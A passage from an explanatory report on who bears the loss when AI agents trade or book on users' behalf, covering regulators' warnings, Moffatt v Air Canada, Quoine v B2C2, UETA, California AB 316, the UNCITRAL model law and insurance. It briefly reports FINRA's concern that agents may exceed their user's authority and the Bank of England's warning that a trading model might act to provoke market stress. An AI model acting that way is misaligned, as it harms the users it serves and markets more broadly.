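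These were simple learning programs that started with no knowledge and improved by trial and error. A language model that trades from a fixed prompt doesn't update itself after each loss, so biased learning may not carry over directly. An agent that keeps notes could develop a similar bias if it wrote "avoid large trades" after one bad day and followed that note from then on.

### What regulators have said

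FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has addressed agents most directly. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that an agent may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". An agent exceeds its actual authority if it trades options when its customer allowed only shares. If it puts the whole account into a single stock because nobody told it not to, it may have exceeded only what the customer intended.

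FINRA also lists agents that act without human approval, and decisions with too many steps for firms to trace easily. It says agents lack the tacit knowledge that supervisors take for granted in employees. A human trader told to sell everything might call to check, even if no rule requires it. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, some firms are exploring agents that devise strategies and execute orders, with varying amounts of human oversight.

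These warnings concern what one firm can supervise, whereas the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have written more about failures across firms. The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed dependence on a few suppliers and increasingly similar trading among the sources of risk. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), accepted that AI could make markets more efficient but warned that firms might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

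Both reports came out before US brokers opened their connections to agents, and they cover AI in general. To detect the herding they describe, a regulator would have to compare orders across brokers and know which model was behind each one. tastytrade already tags the orders that agents submit through its server, and the agents can't remove the tag. If every broker did this and added the model's name, a regulator could at least see whether a sudden fall in prices began with thousands of customers or with one model.

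## Who bears the loss in law

To decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, most legal systems start from the rule that software is not a legal person. It can't own money or be sued, so the law treats its actions as those of the person or company that uses it. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality".

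If a human assistant ignores an instruction and books the wrong hotel room, the employer may have a claim against the assistant. Nobody has a claim against software, so the loss has to fall on one of the people or companies involved.

### What the rule leaves open

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a refundable room, and it books a non-refundable one for $900. The developer's model may have misread the page, but the hotel may also have put its cancellation terms in small print. The booking platform may have left those terms out of its search results, and the traveller may have worded her request badly.

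Under the rule, the hotel can treat the booking as the traveller's own. The rule doesn't settle whether she can cancel because of the mistake, or whether the developer owes her $900. UNCITRAL calls treating the booking as hers "attribution" and separates it from liability, which other laws decide.

It can even be uncertain whose action the law considers an agent's action to be. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. When a traveller uses a consumer agent to book a hotel room, the developer controls most of the agent's settings, but the traveller chose the task and gets the room, so the law would probably treat the booking as hers.

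### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

The best-known case concerned Air Canada's own chatbot. After their grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on the airline's website. The chatbot there wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, booked flights in both directions and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

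In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, among whom it counted the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

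Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. By its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, but it made two $10 errors in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour.

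The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and its decisions don't bind the courts. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company with a clear written term might do better.

The same reasoning would not help a customer whose own agent made the mistake. If Moffatt had used a personal agent that misread a correct page on Air Canada's website, the airline would not have given him false information.

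### Trades at 250 times the market price

In a Singapore case, programs on both sides made the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how it happened:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that placed its own orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange gradually ran short of offers.
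2. B2C2, a trading firm, had software that based its prices on the exchange's offers. When there were too few, the software used a fallback price that its programmer had chosen, 10 bitcoin for one ether.
3. On April 19, the exchange's system calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might not be able to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
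4. That price was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. Under this doctrine, a court can refuse to enforce a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A Singapore court may also refuse if the other side did not know but should have, and behaved unconscionably.

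Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the software made them, so the majority asked whether the software's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he set it to take advantage of that. The court considered anything he learned up to the moment of the trades.

Boonen had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely and didn't know about the exchange's fault. The next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts had already been made. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

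One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked what someone in Boonen's position would have thought if they had known what was happening, and the answer was fairly clear from the email.

### Who knows what a language model will do?

The majority applied its test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so the court could ask him why. A language model's offers depend on its training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever text the agent has just read. Nobody chooses them the way Boonen chose the 10, and the same input can lead to a different offer next time.

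Suppose a hotel accidentally lists a $900 suite for $9, and an agent books it while the traveller is asleep. The people who trained the model have never heard of the hotel, and the traveller asked only for somewhere cheap. The traveller could probably keep the suite under the majority's test, because neither they nor the people who trained the model knew about the mistake. But the model's reasoning might include the words "this price must be an error". Mance's test would let the hotel cancel, because anyone who saw the booking would recognise the mistake.

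The majority's test still works if the user's intention is clear. It also covers what the person running the program knows, so a traveller who tells an agent to look for mispriced rooms could lose the suite. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### The US rules on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, when an electronic agent was typically a program that reordered parts when stock ran low. The District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

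Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no person knew about their actions or read the terms. An electronic agent can also form one with a person. The traveller therefore can't escape the booking just because she never saw it. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake makes the contract invalid.

Section 10 lets people undo some errors. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to check or correct the order. The customer can cancel it, but only by:

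- promptly reporting the error and explaining that they didn't intend the order
- returning the goods, or destroying them if the seller asks
- not using the goods or benefiting from them

The seller can't remove this right in its terms. But it covers errors a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and here the traveller's own agent made the error. Fowler would have faced the same problem, since he asked Operator to find eggs and made no mistake himself. Most shops also show a confirmation page, which normally rules out this kind of claim. An agent can click through that page without its user seeing it.

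Another part of section 10, set out for Maine in the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, applies when a buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure to catch errors in their messages. If only one side follows the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it too, the side that followed it can undo the result. A company that buys through agents could use this rule by agreeing with its suppliers that both will check every order against a list of usual quantities.

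### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The tribunal in Moffatt rejected this kind of argument. The Assembly approved the final version of the bill by 78 votes to none (LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025)), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

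The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence but doesn't create a new right to compensation. As Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) shows, defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was at fault.

Suppose a court holds the developer 50% responsible for the $900 loss, the traveller 30% and the hotel 20%. The traveller would recover $450 from the developer and $180 from the hotel. If the developer's terms validly limit its liability to a $20 monthly fee, she would recover only $200 in total. AB 316 doesn't stop the developer from relying on such a limit.

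### The UN model law

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting has legal force only in countries that enact it. The commission adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it that December. It covers systems that behave unpredictably as well as deterministic ones. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

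An optional article makes an exception to this rule. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. For example, if an office that always buys four boxes of paper suddenly orders 4,000, a regular supplier should suspect a mistake. A new supplier might not, so the office could have to pay.

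The article might have changed the result in Quoine, because its test is what the parties could reasonably have expected rather than why a programmer chose a price. But it would be harder to apply if nobody at the supplier saw the order because the supplier also used an agent. The model law leaves open any claim the user has against the company that provides the agent.

It has had little visible effect so far. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table, dated September 1, covers the commission's other model laws but has no column for this one. Some countries may have used the text without being listed, but it seems unlikely that many have. By comparison, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the commission's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The new Commonwealth text that Slaw describes is meant to help member countries adopt the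 later model laws too.

Little law yet covers purchases that a consumer's agent gets wrong. The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity concerned access to a website, not who pays for a bad purchase.

### Claims over the $900 room

Suppose the traveller lives in the United States and her instruction clearly said "refundable". The hotel's page was also clear, but the agent misread it. She notices the mistake the next morning.

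Her claim against the hotel is weak. UETA allows the agent to form the contract, the hotel said nothing misleading, and it had no reason to know what she wanted. Even the UN model law's optional article wouldn't help her, because the hotel couldn't have known the booking was unexpected. Her best chance is to call immediately and ask the hotel to cancel as a favour, which it may do if it can easily resell the room.

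Her card issuer probably won't have to repay her either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the issuer can reasonably argue that she authorised the payment and only the choice of room was wrong. A signed payment mandate that required a refundable rate would give her better evidence in a dispute.

Her best argument is against the developer, whose agent disobeyed a clear instruction, but that may be the hardest claim to recover money on. The developer's terms may warn that the agent makes mistakes, limit the developer's liability or require arbitration. US courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Her claim would be stronger if the developer had promised that the agent would ask before paying and the agent didn't ask. In California, the developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously,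 but she would still have to prove her claim.

Small changes in the facts can shift the loss to someone else.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The traveller asked only for "a cheap room" | The traveller |
| The hotel's page wrongly described the rate as refundable | The hotel |
| The agent told the hotel she needed a refundable rate, and the hotel ignored it | The hotel |
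| A booking platform left out the hotel's cancellation terms | The platform, if its own terms allow the claim |
| The developer promised a confirmation step, and the agent skipped it | The developer, if its liability limit doesn't apply |

Making a claim also takes time and evidence, and many people would give up long before a hearing. Moffatt waited 15 months for $812.02, even with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The traveller would need her original instruction, the page the agent saw and a record of what it clicked, some of which only the developer may have.

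### What insurance covers

A business's general liability policy mainly covers injuries, damage to property and some claims about advertising. It usually wouldn't cover the $900 booking, because the traveller lost only money. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk that they can add to these policies to exclude claims involving generative AI.

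Professional liability insurance suits an agent's developer better, because it can cover customers' financial losses. Whether it covers a particular AI error depends on the policy. Some insurers sell separate AI cover. In 2025 Armilla introduced a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An error within the tool's normal error rate might therefore not qualify.

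Correlated failures are a particular problem for insurers. If 100 unrelated travellers each lose $900 over a year, an insurer can predict the $90,000 total fairly well and charge for it. If a bad update makes one developer's agent misread the word "refundable" in 10,000 bookings, a $900 loss on each comes to $9 million at once. An insurer may respond by limiting the total it will pay for a single fault, which leaves the developer to cover the rest.

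Individuals have fewer options. Ordinary travel insurance generally covers cancellations for listed causes such as illness, and an AI agent's choice of the wrong rate is not generally among them. American Express covers eligible agent errors, but only for some agents and purchases.

### Who should pay

The best argument for making users pay is that they choose to delegate and know what they want. They can set a spending limit or ask to approve each booking, while a hotel can't see their instructions. If users could cancel whenever they blamed an agent, some would do so because their plans had changed. Hotels might then refuse agents, as United has done for flights. But the traveller gave a clear instruction and had no practical way to inspect the model or predict that it would misread the page.

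The developer can correct a fault for all its users at once. Suppose its agent makes a million bookings a year, 0.5% go wrong, and each error costs the user $200 after refunds, for a total loss of $1 million. If the developer had to bear that loss, it could cover it by charging another $1 per booking, and it would save $500,000 a year by halving the errors. If users bear the loss, the developer benefits from reducing errors only indirectly, by keeping their trust.

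Making developers pay for every loss would go too far, because they can't know that a user who asks for "somewhere quiet" means no nightclub next door. Users would also have less reason to give careful instructions. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and with a free open-source harness like OpenClaw, it may not be clear which developer should pay.

Merchants control how clearly they display their terms, and they can often undo a mistake most cheaply. If the hotel can resell the room for $850, cancelling costs it $50 but saves the traveller $900. A short cancellation period for bookings made by agents would take advantage of this difference, much as UETA already encourages sellers to let people correct their errors. It would work less well the night before arrival, when the hotel may not find another guest. A hotel that described its room accurately could also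 fairly object to paying for errors made by another company's software.

The developer should pay whatever the hotel can't recover by reselling the $900 room, because the instruction was clear, the page was accurate, and only the developer could have made the agent read the page correctly. If the traveller had asked for "a cheap room", she should bear the loss. A law that divided losses this way would require a reliable record of the instruction, and developers would have to give users access to it.
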